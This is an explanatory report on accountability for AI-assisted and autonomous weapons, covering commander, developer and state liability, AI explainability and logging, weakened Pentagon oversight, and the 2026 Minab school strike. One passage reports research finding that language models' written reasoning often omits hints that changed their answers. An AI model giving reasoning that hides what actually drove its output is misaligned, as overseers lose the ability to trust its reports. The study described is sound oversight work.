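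In the bus case the test report makes the danger foreseeable, and a commander cannot escape a "should have known" standard by not reading the report. It is harder to say what he should know about a weapon that keeps learning after its tests. Jenks describes one that adds new targets to its library while it circles above the battlefield. An enemy could cause it to learn the wrong thing, and the earlier test report would not mention the new weakness. Before the commander receives the weapon, engineers will also have decided how much risk it takes, and he might have chosen differently.

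One remedy is better training. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, cited by Zamani, recommends rigorous technical instruction so that commanders understand a system's particular limits, not just that it might go wrong. Training would also make it harder for a commander to claim afterwards that he did not understand the test report.

### Developers and contractors

The engineers knew about the weakness before the commander did. But a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and programmers usually work in peacetime, before anyone knows where their weapon will be used. Gaeta concludes that, in principle, programmers cannot be guilty of war crimes when the system fails. Bo disagrees because programmers help decide how a weapon will follow the law and still influence it after launch. In her view, they could be liable if they understood and foresaw the risk of a crime.

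Gaeta's point about timing would not protect an engineer who updates the software during a war. Prosecutors would still struggle to prove intent, because the Rome Statute generally requires people who assist a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A company that sells a weapon for destroying tanks does not act for the purpose of destroying buses. The engineers in this case reported the weakness. If they had hidden it, a national court might convict them of fraud or manslaughter, and the commander would have a much better defence.

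The officials who tested and approved the weapon might also be held responsible. Jenks discusses "procurement or acquisition accountability", an idea from Geoff Corn, another American military lawyer. It would make testers criminally liable if they knew or should have known that a weapon might, for example, mistake a school for a command post, and could have reduced the risk but did not. Gaeta similarly suggests that courts could extend states' existing duty to review new weapons to the individuals who carry out the reviews. She calls this a hypothesis that needs further study.

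The passengers' families could also sue the manufacturer, but in the United States they would probably lose. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that military contractors are not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. The test report could serve as that warning.

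American law also largely bars claims that arise from combat. Families of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992.

### The state

State responsibility avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on anyone's guilt. International law treats the acts of a country's armed forces as acts of the state. Under Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

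Bérénice Boutin, a legal scholar based in the Netherlands, argues that a state is responsible only if human conduct caused the violation. If nobody can stop a weapon after launch, she says, the launch may be too weakly connected to what the weapon did later. She proposes treating the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control. Gaeta thinks the difficulty rests on a misunderstanding, because the state is responsible for an attack its armed forces carried out, whichever weapon they used. Under both views, the state is responsible for the attack on the bus.

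It is less clear whether a mistaken attack breaks the law at all. Abhimanyu Jain, who worked with Gaeta and Bo on a research project about these weapons, argues that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the ban on attacking civilians. Gaeta and Bo reply in *Introduction* that the ban has no such exception and that the general rules of state responsibility do not list error as an excuse. If Jain is right, the state could try to defend the attack on the bus as a reasonable mistake, but that would be hard to show given a published error rate of 4% and a main road full of traffic.

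The larger problem is making the state pay. Courts in other countries generally cannot hear claims against it for what its armed forces did in a war. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so victims depend on their own government to bring a case there. Mako adds that victims may be unable to get the evidence they need if the weapon's design and training data are secret. Iran did take the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. After seven years, the two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

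### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation without convicting anyone of a crime. In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for "war torts", which she initially limited to serious violations of the law of war involving autonomous weapons. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict generally, including harm from lawful attacks. National law already has similar rules for some dangerous activities. A company that uses explosives, for example, may have to pay for a neighbour's injuries even if it took every precaution.

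Under this scheme the passengers' families would have to prove that the attack caused the deaths and that the state was responsible for it, but not what the commander knew. The state would also have a financial reason to reduce the 4% error rate or keep the weapon away from busy roads. At present armies sometimes make condolence payments, but they choose whether to pay and how much.

A wealthy state might treat compensation as a running cost and keep using the weapon. Compensation also does not provide the public condemnation that a criminal trial can. Crootof intends war torts to work alongside criminal law, so this objection applies only if they replace it. The harder problem is political. States would have to agree to pay for harm that is currently lawful and create a body that could hear the claims and see secret evidence.

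### Do human soldiers answer for their mistakes?

Heller doubts that autonomous weapons create a special problem, because human soldiers also cause many deaths for which no one is criminally liable. In his 2023 article, quoted by Bo, he points out that a soldier commits no war crime by attacking a vehicle while "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank", or when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions. Heller thinks a gap in liability for autonomous weapons would matter only if it were larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers, and he expects it to be smaller because machines will eventually identify targets better.

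An American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, supports his description of present practice. In October 2015 a gunship crew mistook the hospital, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody. General Votel, who presented the findings, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

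Bo accepts that this gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it to laws that concentrate on intended harm, a lack of political will, and the belief that some mistakes will always happen. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in an air strike can blame someone else. The targeting officer can blame pressure from the commander, and the commander can blame the intelligence. AI adds people and steps to this process. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors properly, because armies lack good statistics on human errors and many errors come from people and software together.

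Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that the comparison is empirical. A state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that it would obey the law of war at least as well as soldiers in the same situation. He cites psychological research on human error as evidence that such comparisons are possible. He defends the comparison of accuracy but does not return to the argument about accountability.

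Heller is right that critics should not demand a culprit for every machine error while excusing similar human ones. But a lower error rate may not narrow the accountability gap if machines carry out more attacks. Soldiers who hit the wrong vehicle in 3% of 200 attacks make six mistakes, while machines that do so in 1% of 2,000 attacks make 20. The comparison with human error also does little to excuse the commander in the bus case, because he knew that his weapon sometimes could not distinguish a bus from a tank, whereas Heller's soldier honestly believes that he is attacking a tank.

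Bo's objection to comparisons goes too far, because an army that has to choose between sending a crew and sending a machine needs some estimate of which would kill fewer civilians. Her better point is that a long history of unpunished mistakes is no reason to accept more of them.

### Is new law necessary?

The United States and some other governments say existing law is sufficient if developers take it into account and states review their weapons properly. Other states, many of them in the Global South, want more explicit rules. Delegates at United Nations talks seem to agree that legal responsibility lies with humans, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute, but that principle does not establish which person a court should convict.

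The American position is more convincing about commanders' duties than about penalties. The commander was already required to take feasible precautions to avoid hitting the bus, so that duty doesn't need a new treaty. But if he ignored the 4% figure, he may not be punishable under the Rome Statute.

Zamani describes several proposals for filling the gap. The philosopher Luciano Floridi would hold designers, users and supervisors liable together if they knew of foreseeable harm. Alice Giannini would accept indifference to civilian deaths in a system's design or oversight in place of intent. Gabriel Hallevy would treat some patterns in a program's behaviour as a form of criminal intent and make the system itself liable, which would leave the court with nobody it could usefully punish. In *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, Kuwali recommends a "chain of responsibility" that assigns separate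 duties to designers, programmers, commanders and the state.

Clear duties for each person would help, but a new crime of recklessly attacking civilians would address the gap in the bus case more directly. It could also cover attacks by human crews, which would address Jenks's question of why people should tolerate uncertainty in human decisions but not in those that involve AI. The main objection is that commanders must take risks, and fear of prosecution could make them avoid lawful attacks. Courts could limit this effect by convicting only people who knew of a serious risk and had no adequate reason to take it. Stopping tanks that were about to overrun a town might be an adequate reason to use the weapon, but saving an hour would not.

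### Harms without a culprit

Under current law, a court could convict a commander who wanted to hit the bus, and probably one who was virtually certain that his weapon would hit civilians. Where national law punishes recklessness or negligence, a court could also convict a commander who took the chance that the road would be quiet. In any of these cases, the state would owe reparation for an unlawful attack, even if the victims' families had no court in which to claim it.

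If the passengers had died because their bus was beside a tank, and the expected civilian harm was not excessive, the attack could have been lawful and nobody would owe them anything. No one is criminally liable for a weapon's first failure if no one could reasonably have foreseen it. Jenks compares this with how the law already treats human mistakes. The first failure makes a second one foreseeable, but a prosecutor can use that only if somebody recorded the first failure and told the next commander about it.

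## How much can commanders, investigators and the public find out about an AI-assisted decision?

Investigators can often establish what data a system used, what it recommended and who approved the attack, if the armed force kept a record and lets them read it. They find it much harder to establish why the system recommended that target, because nobody can yet tell from inspecting a large neural network why it produced a particular output. In practice, missing records and secrecy are probably greater obstacles than the difficulty of interpreting the software. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where several of the offices that should investigate civilian deaths or oversee military AI have lost staff or never filled their posts.

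### Why a neural network has no rule to show

An investigator could read the decision trees in early decision-support systems. A tree might contain the rule "flag any building that emits military radio signals and has two vehicles beside it", and anyone could see which conditions had led the system to flag a farmhouse.

A neural network turns an image into numbers and passes them through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies a simple function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The last layer produces a score for whether the image shows, say, a command post. During training, a program adjusts the weights, of which there may be billions, until the scores fit examples that people have labelled. Nobody writes a rule for recognising command posts, and usually no single weight stands for "vehicle".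 If the network gave a farmhouse a score of 87%, an investigator could list every multiplication behind that score and still not know whether the vehicles in the image or the shadow of a tree had made the difference.

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The simplest method is to cover part of the image and run the network again. If covering the vehicles lowers the score from 87% to 30%, but covering the yard leaves it at 87%, the score evidently depended on the vehicles and not on the laundry in the yard.

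Such tests can expose a bad model. In 2016 the computer scientist Marco Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Attribution highlighted the snow, showing that the classifier was detecting it. Ten of 27 students who had taken a machine-learning course trusted the classifier before they saw the highlighted snow, and three did afterwards.

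But attribution shows which parts of the image the network was sensitive to, not whether it classified the vehicles as army trucks or tractors. It can also mislead. If either vehicle alone is enough for a high score, covering them one at a time doesn't change the score, and the test suggests that neither mattered. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers and found that some popular attribution methods still highlighted nearly the same parts of the image. Those methods mostly traced the outlines of objects and revealed little about what the networks had learned.

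A confidence score has a clear meaning only if it is calibrated. If a system that looks for command posts is calibrated, about 87 of every 100 sites it scores at 87% are command posts. If only 60 are, the score is too high. Engineers can correct this with new labelled examples, but the correction holds only while the battlefield resembles those examples. If the enemy moves its command posts from farmhouses to schools, the true figure for sites scored at 87% may be quite different, and the screen will not show the change.

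### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can also explain in ordinary prose. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the Maven targeting system has used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer can read such a draft far more easily than a highlighted image, but the draft is further model output and does not record the computation that produced the ranking.

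In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had more encouraging results the same year. When a clue was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. Simple influences are therefore the most likely to go unmentioned, and they are common in targeting. The word "urgent" in a file, for example, might move a building up the target list while the written justification discussed only the building's military value.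 All these models are now old, and the reasoning of later ones may reveal more.

A lawyer can still check whether the facts and the law in the draft are right, which is useful whatever caused the ranking. An investigator looking for the cause would do better to delete the word "urgent", run the model again many times, and see whether the building drops down the list. Chupilkin used the same logic when he added one sentence about alignment to a question about war. This test requires the original model and inputs.

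### What the commander's screen leaves out

A commander can be badly informed even if the model works perfectly. The data that Maven combines on its map can differ greatly in age. Suppose the radio signal from the farmhouse is from this morning, the satellite image is four months old and the database entry for the building is six years old. If the screen shows one symbol, a score and "updated 06:10", the commander may think that everything is recent, although the time refers only to the signal. Sources told CNN that old intelligence lay behind the strike on the school in Minab.

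Explaining how the neural network works would not correct an error in the file it was given, because the network may have processed that file flawlessly. The screen could instead show the source and date of each piece of evidence, put the oldest piece that the identification depends on at the top, and warn the staff if nobody has checked for schools and hospitals since that date. This would slow the staff down a little, and a commander who has to approve hundreds of targets in a day may not read the information.

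Words for certainty can also be misread. If an analyst writes "probable" to mean 60% and a commander takes it to mean 90%, the commander has approved a different risk from the one the analyst reported. A 2022 Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm told the Joint Staff to standardise these terms across operations and intelligence. The Pentagon's inspector general judged that the changes might not achieve what the plan intended, but the Joint Staff disagreed (Department of War Inspector General, 2026). The inspector general also found that regional commands still needed common standards for positive identification, the certainty about a target that a force requires before it attacks.

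Commanders also need to know how often the software is right. Military Times puts Maven's rate of correct identification at roughly 60%, citing Defense Department data. Bloomberg published a similar figure in 2024, compared with 84% for soldiers, and reported that Maven's rate could fall below 30% in snow. The current system may well be better, but commanders still need the rate for the conditions they are operating in, such as snow, rather than an average.

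### What a log must hold

To reconstruct a strike months later, an investigator would need most of the following.

| Entry in the log | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and score thresholds | Which program to run again |
| Every input, with its source and date | Whether the data were old, false or incomplete |
| The recommendation and score, exactly as the screen showed them | What the commander saw |
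| The alternatives on the screen, and the sites that the software left out | Whether a better choice was available |
| How long each reviewer spent, and which files she opened | Whether she could have checked the evidence |
| Who approved, who objected and why | Whom to question |
| Orders about pace, such as a daily number of targets | Whether superiors left enough time |
| The damage assessment and later corrections | Whether anyone learned of the mistake |

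The log has to include the model's output, because running the model again may not reproduce it. Jensen and colleagues often got different answers when they repeated a question. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time the investigation starts.

The US National Archives tells agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results if they rely on it in making decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a briefing by 11 November 2026 on how long it keeps AI inputs and outputs. They argue that President Trump's own exchanges with chatbots are presidential records, which belong to the public.

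Guidance does not ensure that anyone keeps a usable record. The Pentagon had a database for tracking progress on the civilian-harm plan, but the inspector general could not get into it, and policy officials said its entries were incomplete and inaccurate. The database contained little more than officials' reports on 133 tasks, and recording those is far simpler than logging thousands of strikes.

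Autonomous weapons pose a further problem because the explosion that destroys the target may also destroy the log. A weapon could transmit its data before impact, but an enemy can jam the signal or use it to locate the weapon. Investigators found readable computers in the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia, but they cannot count on doing so again. For most such attacks, the best record will be of the software version, target profile and limits on time and area that people chose before launch.

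### Systems that keep learning

Most military AI is static, meaning its weights do not change after training. A continual-learning system keeps adjusting its weights with new data after it enters service. Homeland Security Newswire points out that certification shows only that a system met certain requirements under certain conditions at a particular time. If the system changes afterwards, the certificate describes an earlier version.

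Suppose testers approve a weapon on Monday, it learns from three days of combat, and on Thursday it attacks an ambulance. To reproduce the mistake, an investigator needs the weights as they were when it attacked, or Monday's copy and every later update in the right order. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Saving it every hour for 30 days would take 720 × 14 = 10,080 gigabytes, or about ten terabytes, which a headquarters could easily store but a small drone could not.

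If an AI weapon attacked an ambulance, running an exact copy of its program would reproduce the error without explaining it. To find the cause, engineers would have to remove suspect training data, retrain the program and see whether it still attacked the ambulance. The enemy may have planted that data by using decoys or camouflage. If 50 weapons each learn from what they encounter in the field, they will soon be running 50 different programs that nobody has tested.

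An army could avoid most of this by freezing the software during operations, collecting the new data, and retraining and retesting at a base before sending out an update. It would adapt more slowly when the enemy changed camouflage, but that seems acceptable for weapons. The problem also still lies mainly in the future. Homeland Security Newswire notes that the self-guided drones in Ukraine do not learn in combat.

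### The double black box

The American legal scholar Ashley Deeks coined the phrase "double black box" for the use of opaque software inside a secret institution. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) starts from the paradox that national security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes and usually the least visible to the public. In a podcast about the book, also called *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), the outer box is this traditional secrecy and the inner one is the AI, whose workings may be obscure even to its makers.

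The two boxes, secrecy and the opacity of AI, are worse together than either alone. Democracies normally let a few trusted people, such as members of intelligence committees, government lawyers and inspectors general, inspect secret programmes on the public's behalf. These people can ask an analyst why she put a house on a list. If a neural network put it there, they can get past the secrecy and still find nobody who knows why. Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book, describes its central question as how to hold the executive branch accountable for its use of AI in national security.

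Suppliers' trade secrets can make it harder to find out how an AI system works. A company may refuse to reveal its training data or test results, and if the contract gives the government no right to inspect them, even an investigator with every security clearance may be unable to see them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists protecting government data and intellectual property rights among the difficulties that agencies report when they buy AI.

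Wood and colleagues, who write from outside the government, admit that some of their account of military AI relies on educated guesses because so many details are classified. European law does not help much, because both the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI contain broad exemptions for national security, as Prabu and Wisniak (2026) point out in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. The EU's highest court has set some limits on when states can invoke national security. For example, a state can keep everyone's communications data on security grounds only if it faces a threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable".

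Some secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew the target profile, meaning the features the software looks for, could disguise his vehicles or make a decoy. But after a mistaken strike, an army could publish the age of a satellite image and the number of minutes a reviewer spent on a file without helping the enemy much.

### Congress

In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats and 46 senators wrote to the Pentagon about the Minab strike. The House members asked whether Maven had helped to select the school. Military Times reported later that month that the legislators were still waiting for an official explanation.

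Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in general terms that spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions." That could be true of the final approval, but it doesn't explain how software found and ranked the targets. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, explains that American law makes commanders responsible for decisions to strike but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. The Pentagon's repeated assurance that it follows the law therefore doesn't show where in that process it uses AI.

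The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body that promotes human rights but cannot legislate, held a public hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. According to its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing put expert criticism on the public record, but it could not reveal much about any particular strike because nobody who knew the details testified.

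Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence the same month to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate two incidents, one of them Minab. In the other, American forces reportedly prepared to intercept a ship, then called off the operation, after a special operations command distributed intelligence that may have contained an AI fabrication. The senators relied on press reports for both incidents, which shows how little even the leading members of the defence and intelligence committees had learned through official channels. As members of the minority party, they could ask for documents but not compel anyone to produce them.

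### Inspectors general and civilian-harm staff

An inspector general can demand documents that legislators and journalists never see. The inspector general's evaluation of 13 May 2026 is the most detailed public account of the American system for learning about civilian deaths. It covers the staff and records that an investigator of an AI-assisted strike would need, although it is not about AI.

The plan it evaluated had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. Then the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed to abolish or shrink the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the plan's main expert body. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the work largely stopped anyway. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army stopped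 funding a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open on 1 October 2025. The centre needed the database for three of its nine legal duties. The Pentagon did not fully meet any of the objectives.

The inspector general concluded that the department might be failing to comply with a policy on civilian casualties that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that reviews were under way and that no plan to ensure compliance was needed. The Joint Staff objected that the department was still meeting its legal duties but, according to the inspector general, offered no new evidence.

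On the day the report appeared, the American commander of the war in Iran said his forces had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). The abandoned database could have helped them corroborate such reports.

Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work of the staff it cut. According to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, his investigation found that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and the equivalent team at Central Command from ten to one. The remaining staff may not investigate Minab. Service members now use Maven and other systems to assess where civilians are. If Maven's data wrongly show that a building is empty,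 an assessment that relies on the same data will probably also miss a family inside.

There are also doubts about the inspector general. President Trump dismissed the previous one in January 2025, and Just Security, an online law journal, reports concerns that his successor's ties to the administration make the office less independent. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the May report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Yet the report severely criticises the administration's conduct, and Just Security notes that many of its findings match earlier research by CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in war. The report's weakness is that it describes institutions without examining strikes.

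The Department of War Inspector General's first quarterly report on the war, *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), is less informative. Its table of contents has headings for American casualties, spent munitions and damaged embassies, but none for civilian harm or AI. In May, the Inspector General announced a review of how Southern Command chooses its targets, and that review may show more.

### Testing offices

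Testers could find a system's weaknesses before anyone dies, but in May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous size. A separate Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the department use AI safely, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which summarises an October GAO report. The department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI strategy, and the working council meant to coordinate them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

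ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to fill the posts and to give the council a charter. But officials had told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was being reorganised. Most of the ten parts of the department that the GAO surveyed had at least begun to set up oversight of their AI.

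### Is a good test record enough?

Some people think explanation gets too much attention, because what matters is whether a system works. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because experience and trials showed that it did. By the same reasoning, an army could use an opaque system that had made fewer mistakes than people in realistic tests, and it should not accept more civilian deaths in order to have a system that is easier to understand.

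The comparison with medicine is imperfect because doctors usually find out whether the patient recovered, whereas an army that bombs a house often does not find out who was inside. Suppose 50 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target and investigators discover only ten of them. The recorded error rate will be 1%, although the true rate is 5%. An army can therefore demonstrate reliability in war only if it looks for its own mistakes, and the Pentagon cut the staff and the database meant for that work.

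Test conditions may also differ from those where the system is used. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of software that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside, the same behaviour may be ordinary farm work, but the software will still flag it as hostile.

A low error rate would not tell the farmhouse family's relatives why the army attacked this house. A court also has to decide whether the commander took feasible precautions given what he knew. The commander owes them his reasons, and he can give most of them without examining the neural network's inner workings. He can say what evidence showed a command post, how old it was, who looked for civilians and how many deaths he expected. If he can say only that the software gave the house 87%, he should have found an adequate reason before attacking.

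Test results should settle whether an army may use a system at all. A commander who has time to choose a target should also have reasons for the choice that he could later give to a court. A ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a missile doesn't have time to work out such reasons, so for them a good test record has to be enough.

### Human reasons and audit trails

People's explanations of their own decisions are less trustworthy than they sound. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and people preferred the one on the far right by almost four to one. They said they had chosen on quality, and nobody mentioned the position. An officer explaining an air strike may also sincerely give the wrong reasons for it.

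*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* argues that software can make command decisions more transparent, because it can record what information was available and which options the commander rejected. This record provides evidence for holding the commander to account and does not excuse him. For example, even before modern AI, investigators used the USS Vincennes's computer records to correct the crew's account of the shooting down of Flight 655.

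A log can also lead people to blame the wrong person. It will show that a reviewer approved a target after 20 seconds, but not that her commander had shouted at her for being slow. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* warns of a "moral car wash", in which scores and procedures let leaders feel that a machine has authorised the violence and that they are not responsible for it. The log should therefore include orders about pace.

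The same work distinguishes accountability from traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output. The Vincennes case shows that an output can be traceable without anyone being held accountable. The Pentagon published a censored version of its investigation within two months, including the computer's data, but punished nobody.

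## What is known about the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. There is strong evidence that the missiles were American, and officials blame an intelligence record that still listed the school as part of a military base. It is much less clear whether AI contributed. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so nearly everything outsiders know about the decision to strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

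### The morning of the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images that The New York Times (2026) examined show a fence built between 2013 and 2016, three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

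The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives the fullest public account of the morning, based on interviews, videos and satellite images. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father fetched his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later, while other children were still waiting for their parents.

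The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings in the compound but could not establish how many weapons hit the school. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times.

The physical evidence fits that account but doesn't quite prove it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that eight munitions experts identified a Tomahawk in a video, but the missile was hitting a building near the school. Iranian television showed fragments that also looked like parts of a Tomahawk, though KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* notes that nobody could confirm where they had landed. The United States is the only country in the war that uses these missiles,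 and by 11 March US investigators had preliminarily found that the country was responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that an American mistake was possible but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

The reported death tolls differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept out most foreign journalists. Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that Iran's ambassador in Geneva first put the toll at 150 students. Iranian officials later told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. State media gave a figure of 168, which some news organisations report as the total and others as the number of children, with another 14 adults killed. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving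 strike that hit Iranian school*.

The best-documented count is by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths. It identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that only sources tied to the Iranian government had confirmed any figure (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Airwars' list largely resolves that objection because other researchers can check each name.

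### From the database to the target list

The errors that reportedly led to the strike began years before the war. Almost all of this account comes from unnamed officials, although several news organisations found sources who agree on the main points.

1. American intelligence had classified the site as a naval facility. The target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
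2. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a separate program that had no link to the target database. The Associated Press' source said the analyst had recognised the building as a school, whereas Bloomberg's sources mentioned only remarks about modifications.
3. The Defense Intelligence Agency sent US Central Command, which ran the war, data that still labelled the building a military target. Central Command's officers used the data to set the coordinates.
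4. The Pentagon's target-development software displayed warnings that some records were old and needed checking. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved targets in spite of them, and two said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, as Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, explains, so many fixed sites still had old records.
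5. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
6. Commanders approved it. Nobody from the shrunken civilian-harm team had reviewed the site, and it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting, which is optional.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This finding complicates the earlier account, but both could be true, since a report of a commander's presence would be more believable if the database listed the building as military. If the report was recent, however, somebody was paying attention to the site shortly before the attack and had a better chance to notice the school.

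### What Maven and Claude did

The strongest evidence that AI mattered comes from the officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg. They said some of Central Command's staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Preparing lists of proposed targets took hours in past conflicts, but with Maven, staff did much of this work in several minutes.

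Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The change suggests that Palantir could have built such a check before the war, though it does not show that the earlier version malfunctioned.

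The role of Anthropic's language model Claude is even less certain. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times reported that Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest and does not create targets directly. The newspaper's sources thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. No published evidence shows that Claude processed the record on the school.

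Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran. He also said that its use would not have crossed the company's red lines because "a human made that final call, not Claude", according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). His statement may settle whether the military kept to Anthropic's terms, but it leaves open whether Claude influenced the choice of targets.

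Central Command has said very little about the strike. In March its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said it would be inappropriate to comment during an investigation. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said more about the campaign as a whole, saying that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

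### Old data, haste or reliance on AI?

Old data can cause a disaster like this without any AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military assumed that the CIA had checked the site, and the resulting air strike killed three people. In Minab too, the error probably would not have happened without the false record, because a site that the database listed as a school should have come off the target list.

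The record does not show why nobody corrected the error. One possible reason is haste. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and officials told Bloomberg that this shortened the time for finalising targets. Another possible reason is reliance on AI, as officers may have skipped checks because they thought Maven had done them. Both may have contributed, and the Pentagon's files could show how much each mattered.

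| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
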